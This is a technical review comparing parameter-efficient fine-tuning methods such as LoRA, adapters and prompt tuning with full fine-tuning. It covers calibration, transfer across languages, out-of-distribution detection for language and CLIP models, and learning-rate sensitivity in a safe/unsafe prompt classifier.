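Cohen and colleagues tested on new domains. In one experiment, they trained on 270 sentences in Egyptian Arabic and tested on other dialects. In another, they trained on 77 pairs of sentences from fiction and tested on another genre. Adversarial training improved the results in both cases, but the researchers used only LoRA, so they didn't compare it with full fine-tuning.

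He and colleagues make that comparison for changes of language, training XLM-R-large on English and testing it in many languages. On average across the languages other than English, adapters beat full fine-tuning by 1.6 points at labelling parts of speech and by 2.6 at finding names. Judging from the published averages, adapters had no clear lead in English on either task, so these gains reflect better transfer. But on XNLI, adapters led by about as much in English as in the other languages.

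He and colleagues also varied the amount of XNLI training data. With adapters of width 64, their lead over full fine-tuning in the other languages was 0.4 points with 5% of the data, 0.9 with 10%, 0.4 with 20% and 0.4 with all 400,000 examples. If the lead came from less overfitting, it should have shrunk as the data grew. He and colleagues suggest that adapters instead preserve more of the model's knowledge of the other languages, which it learned only in pretraining.

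## Calibration of fine-tuned language models

Fine-tuning changes both a language model's accuracy and its confidence, and one can improve without the other. PEFT has a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than full fine-tuning in many experiments but a higher one in others. The results differ partly because of how long the models trained and which examples the researchers scored. All ECE values below are percentages.

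### Confidence before and after fine-tuning

He, Chen and Zhu argue that full fine-tuning damages the calibration that language models acquire in pretraining. They first hid 15% of the tokens in texts from seven datasets and had the pretrained RoBERTa-base fill them in. The model had to choose from its whole vocabulary, yet its ECE was only 2.7% to 7.5% across the datasets. With half the tokens hidden, the range was 4.3% to 10.1%.

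They then fully fine-tuned the model on QQP, to recognise questions with the same meaning, and tracked its average confidence. During training, confidence rose on QQP, on paraphrases from Twitter, and on Wikipedia passages, for which neither answer is correct. It was always highest on the Wikipedia passages, where it reached nearly 100% after three passes through the training data. Temperature scaling can't fix this, because with two classes, confidence depends only on the difference between the two logits, and dividing every logit by the same number keeps the larger differences larger.

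The experiment shows that full fine-tuning made the model far too confident on irrelevant text. It is weaker evidence that fine-tuning destroyed existing calibration, because filling in words and classifying sentences are different tasks, and the classifier's output layer is new. The pretrained model may also be well calibrated simply because it learned from so much text that it could memorise little of it. A better test would be to check whether classifiers are better calibrated when training changes the pretrained features less.

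### Three tasks with shifted test sets

He, Chen and Zhu ran this test on three tasks, each with a second dataset from a different source. For inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another), they trained on SNLI and also tested on the more varied MNLI. For paraphrases, they did the same with QQP and Twitter. For the third task, picking the most plausible of four continuations of a sentence, they trained on SWAG and also tested on the harder HellaSWAG. They trained every model for three passes through its data. The table gives accuracy and then ECE, averaged over five runs without temperature scaling.

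| Test set | Full fine-tuning | Adapters | LoRA | Prefix tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-distribution) | 91.9 / 2.21 | 91.3 / 1.32 | 89.9 / 1.28 | 89.1 / 1.68 |
| MNLI (shifted) | 79.9 / 4.06 | 79.2 / 1.98 | 77.5 / 1.70 | 76.1 / 1.53 |
| QQP (in-distribution) | 91.3 / 2.44 | 90.2 / 1.37 | 88.5 / 1.05 | 87.7 / 1.46 |
| Twitter (shifted) | 86.2 / 10.09 | 85.6 / 9.84 | 85.5 / 8.55 | 85.3 / 8.02 |
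| SWAG (in-distribution) | 84.0 / 1.38 | 82.4 / 3.25 | 80.0 / 5.12 | 80.7 / 4.20 |
| HellaSWAG (shifted) | 43.0 / 8.80 | 43.9 / 11.13 | 43.2 / 4.38 | 42.9 / 5.76 |

PEFT has a lower ECE than full fine-tuning in 14 of the 18 comparisons. On MNLI, all three methods cut ECE by more than half. The improvement on Twitter is much smaller, and for adapters it is within the variation between runs. On SWAG, every PEFT method has a higher ECE than full fine-tuning, and LoRA's is nearly four times as high. Adapters are also worse on HellaSWAG.

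The adapters' worse result on HellaSWAG may not mean much, because the result for full fine-tuning depends on the training settings. An earlier full fine-tuning run by Desai and Durrett, which used a constant learning rate and gradient clipping, had an ECE of 11.93 on that dataset. The gap between the two full fine-tuning results is larger than the gap between adapters and full fine-tuning in the table.

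### Does PEFT gain only by fitting less?

PEFT is also less accurate in 16 of the 18 comparisons, so its models may have learned less of the task. He, Chen and Zhu tuned the learning rate only for PEFT, choosing from six values for each task while keeping full fine-tuning at 0.00001. The chosen rates, 0.0001 and 0.0002, were not the highest available, so a higher rate would probably not have closed the gap, but longer training or more trainable parameters might have.

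An overconfident model's ECE rises if it makes more mistakes with the same confidence, so LoRA's lower accuracy on MNLI can't by itself explain its better calibration. Its confidence must have fallen by more than its accuracy. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so LoRA's average confidence was at most 77.5 + 1.7 = 79.2%. If the fully fine-tuned model was overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence was 79.9 + 4.1 = 84.0%. In that case, LoRA lowered average confidence by at least 4.8 points and accuracy by 2.4. A fully fine-tuned model stopped early, at LoRA's accuracy, might show the same pattern, but the table doesn't include one.

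He, Chen and Zhu also tried methods that train every weight while keeping the model close to its pretrained state. One, which penalises distance from the pretrained weights, had an ECE of 0.87 on MNLI and 8.01 on Twitter, and lost about as much accuracy as PEFT. Their own method trains the model to classify and to predict hidden words in Wikipedia text at the same time, using the original model's predictions for the hidden words as targets. Its ECE was 1.20 on MNLI, 1.27 on Twitter and 5.23 on HellaSWAG, and its accuracy was at most 0.8 points below that of ordinary full fine-tuning. A model can therefore be well calibrated on shifted data without frozen weights or a large loss of accuracy. However, the researchers chose this method's settings using validation examples from the shifted datasets too, whereas they chose the PEFT learning rates on in-distribution accuracy alone.

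LoRA can also improve calibration when it is the more accurate method. *HypeLoRA* (Trojan and Gebala, 2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on GLUE tasks. The paper describes the model as RoBERTa-large but gives a layer width of 768, which is the width of RoBERTa-base. The table shows ECE with the standard deviation between runs.

| Dataset | Training examples | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
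| RTE | 2,500 | 10.4 ± 4.5 | 12.4 ± 0.7 |
| MRPC | 3,700 | 11.1 ± 2.3 | 8.8 ± 1.2 |
| CoLA | 8,500 | 13.6 ± 0.8 | 12.0 ± 2.5 |
| SST-2 | 67,000 | 3.5 ± 1.7 | 4.6 ± 0.1 |
| QNLI | 105,000 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 3.6 ± 1.1 |

Only the difference on QNLI is clearly larger than the variation between runs. LoRA halved the ECE there and was slightly more accurate (93.1% against 92.6%), so lower accuracy can't explain the gain. Trojan and Gebala report that LoRA was also better calibrated on MNLI (393,000 training examples). Together with He, Chen and Zhu's results, this suggests that LoRA improves calibration more reliably on large datasets. LoRA had the lower in-distribution ECE on SNLI (549,000 examples) and QQP (364,000), but not on SWAG (74,000). With so few datasets, other differences between the tasks could equally be responsible.

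*HypeLoRA* tests a variant of LoRA in which a second network generates the matrices A and B for every layer. In one version, freezing A at random values lowered the ECE from 11.9 to 10.0 on CoLA and from 4.0 to 2.8 on SST-2, but also lowered the task scores by 3.7 and 0.2 points, respectively. With a simpler generating network, freezing A lowered the CoLA score by 15 points and made calibration worse on both datasets, so fitting the task less well does not always improve calibration.

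Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning. They trained Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B to detect hate speech, and two vision transformers to classify faces. LoRA largely matched the accuracy of full fine-tuning on both training and test data, though some tasks needed a higher rank. Both methods had a fairly low expected calibration error (ECE), and neither was consistently better calibrated, even for the groups of people on whom calibration was worst.

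Ding and colleagues also saw LoRA's probabilities cluster near 0 and 1 and took this as a sign of overconfidence. Probabilities near 1 show that a model is confident, but it is overconfident only if its confidence exceeds its accuracy, and the researchers describe the two as well matched for both methods.

### Calibration on training examples

The largest reported advantage for full fine-tuning is in *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (Steele, 2026). Steele trained RoBERTa-base on 20,000 ordinary SNLI examples and about 1,200 others, each labelled by 100 people. In one run, full fine-tuning had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 1.8, compared with 14.9 for LoRA at rank 16 and 15.2 at rank 4. Average confidence was 96% with full fine-tuning, 80% with LoRA at rank 16 and 76% at rank 4.

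Steele doesn't state which examples these figures describe, but they are almost certainly training examples. With an average confidence of 96% and an ECE of 1.8, the fully fine-tuned model must have answered between 94% and 98% of them correctly, but the same run had an accuracy of 66.7% on held-out examples. A model that has memorised its training examples can be almost certain about them and almost always right, so a low ECE on them is no evidence that its confidence is reliable on new text.

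The ranking might reverse on held-out examples. If average confidence on them were the same as in the published figures, it would exceed accuracy by 29 points for full fine-tuning, 19 for LoRA at rank 16 and 22 for LoRA at rank 4. This is only an illustration, because Steele doesn't report confidence on held-out examples, and models are usually less confident about new examples than about memorised ones.

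Steele also used the same learning rate, 0.00002, for every method to isolate the effect of LoRA's limited rank. In a search on SNLI, He, Chen and Zhu chose a rate ten times as high for LoRA. Steele's LoRA models had probably not finished learning, which would explain why their held-out accuracy was 6 to 13 points below that of full fine-tuning.

### Too little training and too much

Differences in how far models were trained may explain some of these conflicts. A new classifier usually starts with nearly equal scores for all classes, so its confidence is low. If it learns to choose the right class before its scores have spread far apart, it will be underconfident. Training that continues after the model fits its examples tends to make it overconfident, as Guo and colleagues suggested. If so, PEFT models with too little training should be underconfident, and those that make many passes through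 a small dataset should be overconfident.

The evidence for the first prediction is weak. Confidence tends to rise with training, and in Steele's experiment it also rose with the number of trained parameters, but a model with low confidence is underconfident only if its accuracy is higher than its confidence. Steele's rank-4 LoRA model had an average confidence of 76% and an ECE of 15.2. Its accuracy on the scored examples was therefore about 91% if it was underconfident throughout, or about 61% if it was overconfident throughout. The lower figure is much more plausible because the model's accuracy on held-out examples was 54%.

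Results on ambiguous examples also suggest that LoRA was overconfident. Its ECE was 28.9 on the examples that human labellers disagreed about most and 5.5 on those where most of them agreed. Its loss on the ambiguous examples rose during training, while full fine-tuning eventually fitted them. LoRA had apparently learned patterns that suited the clear examples and applied them too confidently to the ambiguous ones.

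Underconfidence is more plausible on SWAG. He, Chen and Zhu always made three passes through the data, so their models trained for about 6,900 steps on SWAG, compared with 51,500 on SNLI. LoRA was 4 points less accurate than full fine-tuning on SWAG, which is consistent with too little training. If LoRA was underconfident, its lower confidence would have helped on HellaSWAG, where accuracy fell by almost half, and LoRA did have the lowest ECE of the four methods there. Adapters don't fit this explanation, since they were worse than full fine-tuning on both datasets. Their results look more like overconfidence on both, but average confidences would be needed to distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

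The second prediction has more support. Trojan and Gebala found that longer training worsened the calibration of LoRA and of all their generated versions on CoLA and SST-2, while task scores were still improving. Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, report much more severe overconfidence. They trained Llama 2 with LoRA on the small version of WinoGrande, where the model decides which of two options completes a sentence. The model was right 68.0% of the time, with an ECE of 30.8.

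An error that large must come from overconfidence, because with two options confidence never falls below 50%. The model must have been nearly certain of most of its answers. LoRA's average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, was 2.75. Giving both options a probability of 0.5 every time would have produced a loss of 0.69. LoRA's loss was much higher because it gave wrong answers with such high confidence. With the medium-sized training set for the same task, accuracy rose to 73.7% and ECE fell to 24.9.

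LoRA does not always make a language model overconfident. When Lin and colleagues used it to train a model to predict words in Wikipedia articles, ECE on the test text was about 1.5. That task closely resembles pretraining, and every word in a text gives the model a prediction to learn from. These results support the view that repeated training on a small classification dataset causes overconfidence, but they don't show whether full fine-tuning would have been more or less overconfident on the same questions.

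### Averaging over many LoRA updates

Ordinary training produces one value for each entry of LoRA's matrices A and B, although many other values might fit the training data about as well. Bayesian methods instead keep a probability distribution over the matrices. To answer a question x, they draw N pairs of matrices from it and average the resulting probabilities:

p(y | x) ≈ (1/N) Σₙ p(y | x, Aₙ, Bₙ)

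The sampled models agree when the training data determine the answer well, so their average stays confident, but when the data don't settle the answer, the models disagree and the average becomes less confident. For example, if three sampled models gave an answer probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.40, the average would be 0.78.

For two classes there is a useful approximation. If the difference between the two logits follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, the average probability is about

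σ(μ / √(1 + πs²/8))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns a difference between logits into a probability. The square root acts as a temperature, but one that depends on the input. With μ = 3, a single model with no uncertainty has a confidence of 0.95. This hardly changes if s = 0.5, but it falls to 0.75 if s = 4.

*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* introduced Laplace-LoRA, which adds a distribution over the LoRA weights after ordinary training. It centres a bell curve on the trained weights and makes it wide in directions where changes hardly affect the loss, and narrow where they matter. Lin and colleagues' Bayesian-LoRA learns the distribution during training. For each of the LoRA matrices A and B, a smaller matrix of random numbers determines the average values, and the method adds further noise around them. The training objective rewards samples that fit the data and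 penalises a distribution that differs from a broad starting one. If the distribution shrank to a single point, the method would reduce to ordinary LoRA.

Lin and colleagues compared these methods on six sets of commonsense questions. They also trained models on one of these sets, OBQA, and tested them on two other sets of science questions and on four MMLU subjects further from the training data (computer science, engineering, law and health). The table shows the average of their ECE values for each group.

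| Method | Six in-distribution tests | Two smaller shifts | Four larger shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 18.0 | 19.0 | 35.5 |
| LoRA with temperature scaling | 6.4 | 7.9 | 18.2 |
| Laplace-LoRA, last layer only | 5.4 | 18.1 | 34.3 |
| Laplace-LoRA, all LoRA weights | 4.8 | 4.3 | 17.2 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 5.0 | 6.7 | 15.2 |

Scaling by a single temperature removes about two thirds of ordinary LoRA's in-distribution calibration error, so most of that error is general overconfidence. The Bayesian methods improve on temperature scaling by only 1 to 1.5 points on those tests. On shifted questions, their advantage is slightly larger if they model uncertainty in all the LoRA weights, but modeling it in the last layer alone hardly helps. None of the methods is well calibrated on the four distant subjects, where accuracy averages about 43%.

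The result for ordinary LoRA may be worse than it needed to be. Lin and colleagues write that they kept the version of each model with the lowest validation loss. LoRA's loss of 2.75 on WinoGrande is hard to reconcile with this, since an untrained model that gave both options equal probability would have scored 0.69. Part of the Bayesian methods' apparent gain could therefore come from stopping training at a better point.

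These question-answering comparisons do not include a fully fine-tuned model. A separate table of mathematics results includes a "Baseline FT", which could mean either full fine-tuning or LoRA. The experiments therefore show how to improve LoRA's calibration, but not whether LoRA is better calibrated than full fine-tuning. PEFT does make the Bayesian approach practical. Lin and colleagues consider full Bayesian inference over all the weights of a large language model infeasible, while their method adds 0.42 million parameters and increases training time by about a fifth. At inference, drawing four samples takes 2.8 times as long as one ordinary prediction.

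### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

In *Probing Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Language Models with Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, Cho, Park and colleagues (2023) tested six GPT models on a separate ability, telling familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. They trained the models to recognise what a user wants, such as to report a lost bank card. In the easier test, the unfamiliar requests were very different from anything in the 150 training classes. In the harder test, all the requests came from Banking77, a set of bank customers' questions, and the unfamiliar ones belonged to classes that the researchers had left out of training.

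The energy score used to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones is, in its simplest form, the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. A high score marks an input as familiar. Two inputs can have the same confidence but different energy scores. Logits of 5 and 1 give a confidence of 0.98, as do logits of 9 and 5, but the energy scores are about 5 and 9. A method can therefore improve detection of unfamiliar inputs without changing calibration.

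The table shows the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen familiar request scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 50%. The PEFT methods train about 1% as many parameters as the model has.

| Method | Far, GPT-2 small | Far, GPT-Neo | Far, GPT-J | Near, GPT-2 small | Near, GPT-Neo | Near, GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 96.8% | 98.0% | 98.4% | 90.1% | 92.5% | 93.7% |
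| LoRA | 96.1% | 98.1% | 98.5% | 91.4% | 94.8% | 95.3% |
| Adapters | 95.8% | 98.1% | 98.5% | 91.3% | 94.4% | 95.4% |
| Prefix tuning | 97.0% | 89.0% | 98.6% | 92.1% | 89.7% | 94.4% |
| Linear probing | 83.0% | 89.4% | 91.9% | 73.0% | 86.6% | 89.1% |

Cho and colleagues tested each PEFT method with three numbers of trained parameters on all six models, giving 54 comparisons with full fine-tuning for each kind of request. On the near requests, PEFT did better in 49 of them, often by one or two points. On the far requests, it did better in only ten, though most of the differences were under a point. The researchers don't report variation between runs, so the consistency of the near results is more persuasive than any single lead. The exception was prefix tuning, which fell well behind on GPT-Neo in both tests. Cho and colleagues note that its training was unstable.

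Linear probing did worst in almost every column even though it leaves the pretrained features unchanged, so keeping them intact is evidently not enough for good detection with this score. The methods that did best on the near requests changed the features somewhat while training few parameters.

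## Confidence of fine-tuned vision-language models

A fine-tuned CLIP model may be miscalibrated on new classes as well as on unfamiliar images. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP* that prompt-tuned CLIP tends to be underconfident on base classes and overconfident on new ones. The main study of fully fine-tuned CLIP instead measures confidence on unfamiliar images of classes in the training data. ECE values are again percentages.

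### Base classes and new classes

Wang and colleagues trained prompts on 16 images of each base class in the 11 datasets of the base-to-new test. ProDA learns a distribution over prompts instead of a single prompt. ProGrad and PromptSRC, like KgCoOp, use the original CLIP to guide training. The last two columns show the ECE on new classes after two corrections explained below.

| Method | Base classes | New classes | New, temperature fitted on base classes | New, distance-aware calibration |
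|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 3.58 | 4.43 | 5.20 | 4.43 |
| CoOp | 2.95 | 13.84 | 12.95 | 7.00 |
| CoCoOp | 3.71 | 6.29 | 9.18 | 4.82 |
| MaPLe | 2.76 | 5.77 | 6.68 | 4.61 |
| ProDA | 5.11 | 4.27 | 7.70 | 3.99 |
| KgCoOp | 5.83 | 4.36 | 8.49 | 4.32 |
| ProGrad | 5.76 | 4.22 | 10.25 | 3.74 |
| PromptSRC | 3.76 | 3.84 | 6.77 | 3.63 |

Large calibration errors on base classes and on new classes mostly occur in different methods. KgCoOp, ProGrad and ProDA have the highest expected calibration error (ECE) on base classes, but their ECE on new classes is slightly lower than zero-shot CLIP's. CoOp has a lower ECE than zero-shot CLIP on base classes but three times its ECE on new classes.

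*Understanding and Mitigating Miscalibration in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and Wei, 2025) confirms that some prompt methods cause overconfidence and others underconfidence. CoOp was overconfident on new classes but well calibrated on base classes, while KgCoOp was underconfident on base classes but well calibrated on new ones. Some prompt methods are poorly calibrated on both, such as DEPT, which had an ECE of 6.0 on base classes and 14.6 on new ones.

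PEFT methods that adapt the image side of CLIP harmed calibration on new classes less than CoOp did. On four of the datasets, the average ECE on new classes was 7.0 for visual prompt tuning, which trains vectors in the image encoder, and 6.7 for CLIP-Adapter, which trains a small module on the image features. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, CoOp averaged 19.2 on the same four datasets and zero-shot CLIP averaged 5.2.

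Zero-shot CLIP isn't always a well-calibrated baseline for fine-tuned models. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) reports that CLIP models can have a higher expected calibration error (ECE) than ordinary image classifiers, depending on the kind and amount of pretraining data. After temperature scaling of both groups, the CLIP models were better calibrated.

### How a prompt changes confidence

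CLIP's score for a class is 100 times the cosine similarity between the image vector x and the class vector wᵢ. If both vectors have length one, the lead of class i over class j is

100 × x·(wᵢ − wⱼ)

One class's score can't exceed another's by more than 100 × ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖, where wᵢ and wⱼ are the two classes' vectors. Classes with nearly identical vectors therefore always get nearly equal scores, and moving the vectors apart makes larger differences possible. Because of the factor of 100, even small movements can change confidence substantially. With only two classes, a difference of 0.02 in similarity gives a confidence of 0.88, and a difference of 0.04 gives 0.98.

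Since CoOp can't change the image vectors, it lowers its classification loss by moving the class vectors apart. Wang, Li and Wei measured the average distance from each class vector to its nearest neighbours on UCF101, a dataset of human actions. CoOp increased this distance for both base and new classes, which share the same prompt. On DTD, a dataset of textures, the gap between the highest score and the average of the others also grew for both groups. Accuracy also rose on the base classes, so confidence still matched accuracy there.

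Strengthening KgCoOp's penalty brought the distances back towards those of zero-shot CLIP. Training still greatly increased accuracy on the base classes, but confidence did not increase as much, which left the model underconfident.

CoOp's overconfidence on new classes comes more from lower accuracy than from higher confidence. Its average accuracy on these classes was 61.7%, down from the zero-shot model's 74.3%, although Wang, Li and Wei, who report these averages, describe accuracy as nearly unchanged. The gap between average confidence and accuracy cannot exceed the ECE, which was 14.6% for CoOp and 4.6% for the zero-shot model. CoOp's average confidence was therefore at most 76.3%, and the zero-shot model's was at least 69.7%. Confidence rose by at most 6.6 points, while accuracy fell by 12.6.

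### Why one temperature is not enough

Suppose a model chooses between two classes for each image, always with a confidence of 0.70, and is right 80% of the time on base classes and 70% of the time on new ones. A temperature of 0.61 raises its confidence to 0.80. This calibrates the model on the base classes but makes it overconfident by 10 points on the new classes, where it was calibrated before.

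Fitting a temperature on base classes lowered KgCoOp's expected calibration error on those classes from 5.8 to 2.8 but raised it on new classes from 4.4 to 8.5. The same correction worsened calibration on new classes for every prompt method except CoOp. CoOp was already well calibrated on base classes, so its fitted temperature was probably close to 1 and had little effect.

Wang and colleagues also fitted a temperature for CoOp on labelled images of the new classes. This lowered the ECE on new classes to 7.6 but raised it on base classes from 3.0 to 13.1. A developer could use a separate temperature for each group, but would normally have no labelled images of the new classes to fit theirs.

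### Adjusting the temperature class by class

Distance-aware calibration (DAC), which Wang and colleagues propose, needs only the class names. For each new class i, it computes the average distance from the class vector to the five nearest base-class vectors. If this distance is dᵢ with the handwritten prompt and dᵢ′ with the learned prompt, DAC multiplies all the scores by

γᵢ = exp(dᵢ − dᵢ′)

whenever the model predicts class i. This is the same as using a temperature of 1/γᵢ. For example, if tuning increases the distance from 0.6 to 0.9, γᵢ is 0.74. A lead of 3 between two classes then shrinks to 2.2, and confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.90. DAC leaves predictions of base classes alone.

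DAC roughly halved CoOp's ECE on new classes, to 7.0, slightly below the ECE obtained with the temperature fitted on labelled images of those classes. It made little difference to KgCoOp and PromptSRC, which were already close to the zero-shot model. DAC corrected confident predictions the most. For CoOp's predictions on textures with confidence around 0.9, confidence exceeded accuracy by 42 points before DAC and 11 points after. In a few cases DAC made calibration worse. For example, CoCoOp's ECE on new classes of satellite image rose from 12.3 to 13.5.

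The formula for γᵢ doesn't involve the image, so DAC can't adjust to a change in the images. *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes a correction for each image. It multiplies the image's scores by αe^(−kz), where α and k are constants and z is the average absolute difference between the class scores of the fine-tuned and original models. This requires running both models on every image. When Lv, Chen and colleagues tracked MaPLe during training on car models, z and the ECE kept rising after accuracy on the base classes had levelled off. They caution that this pattern doesn't prove that the shift in scores causes miscalibration.

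### Changing the training instead

DAC lowers confidence in wrong answers but doesn't correct them. Wang, Li and Wei address both overconfidence and wrong answers with a training penalty that keeps the vectors of nouns from WordNet, a large English lexical database, close to where the original CLIP places them. The penalty doesn't directly restrict the base classes. With CoOp, it lowered the ECE on new classes from 14.6 to 6.5 and raised accuracy from 61.7% to 72.0%. Accuracy and calibration on base classes also improved slightly. Removing the names of the new classes from the list of nouns gave an ECE of 6.8, so the method doesn't depend on having seen those names.

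Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, combine two other penalties. One concerns the margin m, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class:

L_margin = −α × mean(m) + β × variance(m)

One penalty encourages large margins that vary little between images. The other, moment matching, keeps the mean and covariance of the class vectors close to those of the original CLIP but lets individual vectors move. The table shows the ECE with and without both penalties.

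| Method | Base classes: without | Base classes: with | New classes: without | New classes: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 6.35 | 2.93 | 12.45 | 4.79 |
| MaPLe | 3.19 | 2.78 | 5.76 | 4.23 |
| KgCoOp | 6.02 | 5.47 | 3.71 | 3.33 |

CoOp's improvement on base classes depends on an unusually poor starting point. Its ECE without the penalties is more than twice what Wang and colleagues found, largely because of an ECE of 25.7 on aircraft. The model was much more likely to be overconfident than underconfident on aircraft, although Sharifdeen and colleagues treat the improvement there as a correction of underconfidence. Its accuracy on aircraft was only 35%, so underconfidence would have required an average confidence of about 10%. Temperature scaling also did about as well as the penalties on the base classes, with an ECE of 2.96.

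The gain on new classes is more impressive, and CoOp's accuracy on them rose by a point. The penalties also beat DAC's 7.00, but that figure comes from Wang and colleagues' CoOp models, which were trained with different settings.

Moment matching seems to account for most of the improvement on new classes. In a test with MaPLe on ten datasets, Sharifdeen and colleagues report an average ECE of 5.09 with the margin penalty alone, but their scores for the individual datasets average 6.15, the same as MaPLe without the penalty. Adding moment matching lowered the average to 4.48. They explain that the margin penalty can also increase the lead of a wrong answer.

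### Full fine-tuning and shifted images

*Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Oh, Lim and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned all the weights of CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet and measured calibration on the five shifted test sets that Wortsman and colleagues had used. LP-FT starts with linear probing, and FLYP keeps CLIP's contrastive loss. CaRot is the paper's own method.

| Method | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet ECE | Accuracy on shifted sets | ECE on shifted sets |
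|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 68.3% | 5.70 | 58.4% | 7.36 |
| Ordinary full fine-tuning | 81.5% | 8.84 | 57.5% | 21.86 |
| LP-FT | 82.5% | 5.05 | 59.9% | 14.68 |
| FLYP | 82.7% | 6.35 | 59.4% | 18.36 |
| CaRot | 83.1% | 4.70 | 62.6% | 7.91 |

Ordinary full fine-tuning tripled the ECE on the shifted sets, while accuracy fell by less than a point. Nearly all of the extra calibration error therefore came from a change in confidence, almost certainly an increase. CoOp's calibration error on new classes, by contrast, came mainly from lost accuracy.

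CaRot adds two terms to the contrastive loss. One trains the model to imitate a running average of its earlier versions, and the other keeps the columns of the image encoder's final matrix close to orthogonal. The imitation term produced nearly all of the improvement in calibration. By itself it lowered the ECE on the shifted sets from 18.4 to 7.7, while the orthogonality term by itself lowered it only to 18.0. Full fine-tuning therefore doesn't have to make CLIP much worse calibrated under shift.

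However, the results depend on the network. With a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, CaRot had an ECE of 17.1 on the shifted sets, compared with 9.6 for the zero-shot model and 28.0 for ordinary full fine-tuning. LP-FT was worse than ordinary full fine-tuning on ResNet-50 and the larger ViT-L/14, so its advantage in the table doesn't hold for every network.

Oh and colleagues justify CaRot's orthogonality term with an upper bound on calibration error under shift. The bound includes the term d/σ, where d is the number of features and σ is the smallest singular value of their covariance matrix after scaling each feature to a variance of 1. The singular values of such a matrix average 1, so σ can't exceed 1 and the bound is at least d. The calibration error in the theorem can't exceed 1, so the bound doesn't rule out any possible value, and the support for CaRot comes from the experiments.

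### Prompts against full fine-tuning

CoOp's ECE of 13.8 on the base-to-new test and full fine-tuning's 21.9 on Oh and colleagues' test can't show which method is better calibrated, because the first test uses new classes with the same kind of image and the second uses different images of the same classes.

Wang and colleagues also ran FLYP on the base-to-new test, which allows a direct comparison. Its average ECE on new classes was 13.3, almost the same as CoOp's 13.8. FLYP was better on six datasets and CoOp on five, often by a wide margin. On textures, FLYP had 12.3 and CoOp 26.9, but on aircraft FLYP had 36.5 and CoOp 28.4. Freezing the encoders therefore gave CoOp no overall advantage in calibration. KgCoOp's ECE was far lower, at 4.4, but unlike FLYP, it has a penalty that keeps it close to the original CLIP. DAC lowered FLYP's ECE only to 10.4, perhaps because FLYP also changes the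 image vectors, which DAC doesn't account for.

For shifted images, prompt tuning and full fine-tuning have to be compared across papers. Wang, Li and Wei trained prompts on 16 images of each ImageNet class and tested them on four of the five shifted sets, leaving out ObjectNet. The average ECE was 4.8 for zero-shot CLIP, 5.2 for MaPLe and 7.2 for CoOp. On the same four sets, Oh and colleagues' results average 7.3 for zero-shot CLIP and 20.4 for ordinary full fine-tuning. Prompt tuning appears to harm calibration much less, but the prompt-tuned models trained on 16,000 images and the fully fine-tuned ones on more than a million. The two papers must also have used different prompts or test procedures, because their zero-shot results differ by 2.5 points for the same version of CLIP.

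## How the choice of training settings changes the verdict

Many of the gaps between full fine-tuning and PEFT are only a few points, and a poorly chosen learning rate can lower either method's score by as much. In one comparison from October 2026, full fine-tuning led LoRA by two points, but the lead disappeared once the researchers tuned each method's learning rate.

### Classifying prompts as safe or unsafe

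In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained models to label user prompts as safe or unsafe. They trained on 29,095 prompts from the Aegis 2.0 collection and tested on 1,709 others from it. They compared an encoder, which reads a text in both directions, with a decoder, which reads only from left to right. Both have about 400 million parameters and the same pretraining data. They applied LoRA with rank 16 to every linear layer, which trained about one-fiftieth as many parameters as full fine-tuning. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracies on safe and unsafe prompts.

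The researchers first took their learning rates from earlier work, 0.0002 for LoRA and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning. Over 15 runs of the encoder with different random seeds, full fine-tuning averaged 84.63% and LoRA 82.57%.

### Testing for equivalence

An ordinary significance test checks whether a difference of zero is compatible with the data. If it is, the methods may still differ, because a small or noisy experiment can miss a real difference. An equivalence test instead checks whether the data rule out a difference large enough to matter. Before seeing the results, the researchers choose a margin, the largest difference they would regard as unimportant. They then run two tests, one in each direction, to see whether they can rule out a true difference larger than the margin. If each test uses the 5% level, the methods count as equivalent when the 90% confidence interval for the difference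 lies entirely between minus and plus the margin.

For n runs of each method, the interval is

D ± t × √((s₁² + s₂²)/n)

where D is the difference between the averages, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations between runs, and t is a constant, 1.70 for 15 runs of each method. The standard deviations were 1.99 points for LoRA and 0.39 for full fine-tuning, so the interval is 2.06 ± 0.89, or 1.17 to 2.95. Alderete and colleagues had set a margin of 2 points. The interval excludes zero, so full fine-tuning did better, but it extends to both sides of 2, so the test was inconclusive about whether the lead was small enough to ignore. With a margin of 3 points the same data would have shown equivalence, and with a margin of 1 they would have ruled it out.

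The researchers then tried six learning rates for each method, with five runs at each, and scored the encoder on separate validation prompts:

| Learning rate, as a multiple of the first choice | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 2.5 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 86.3% | 86.9% | 86.2% | 83.6% | 80.5% | 68.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.9% | 86.8% | 86.8% | 86.6% | 84.8% | 83.2% |

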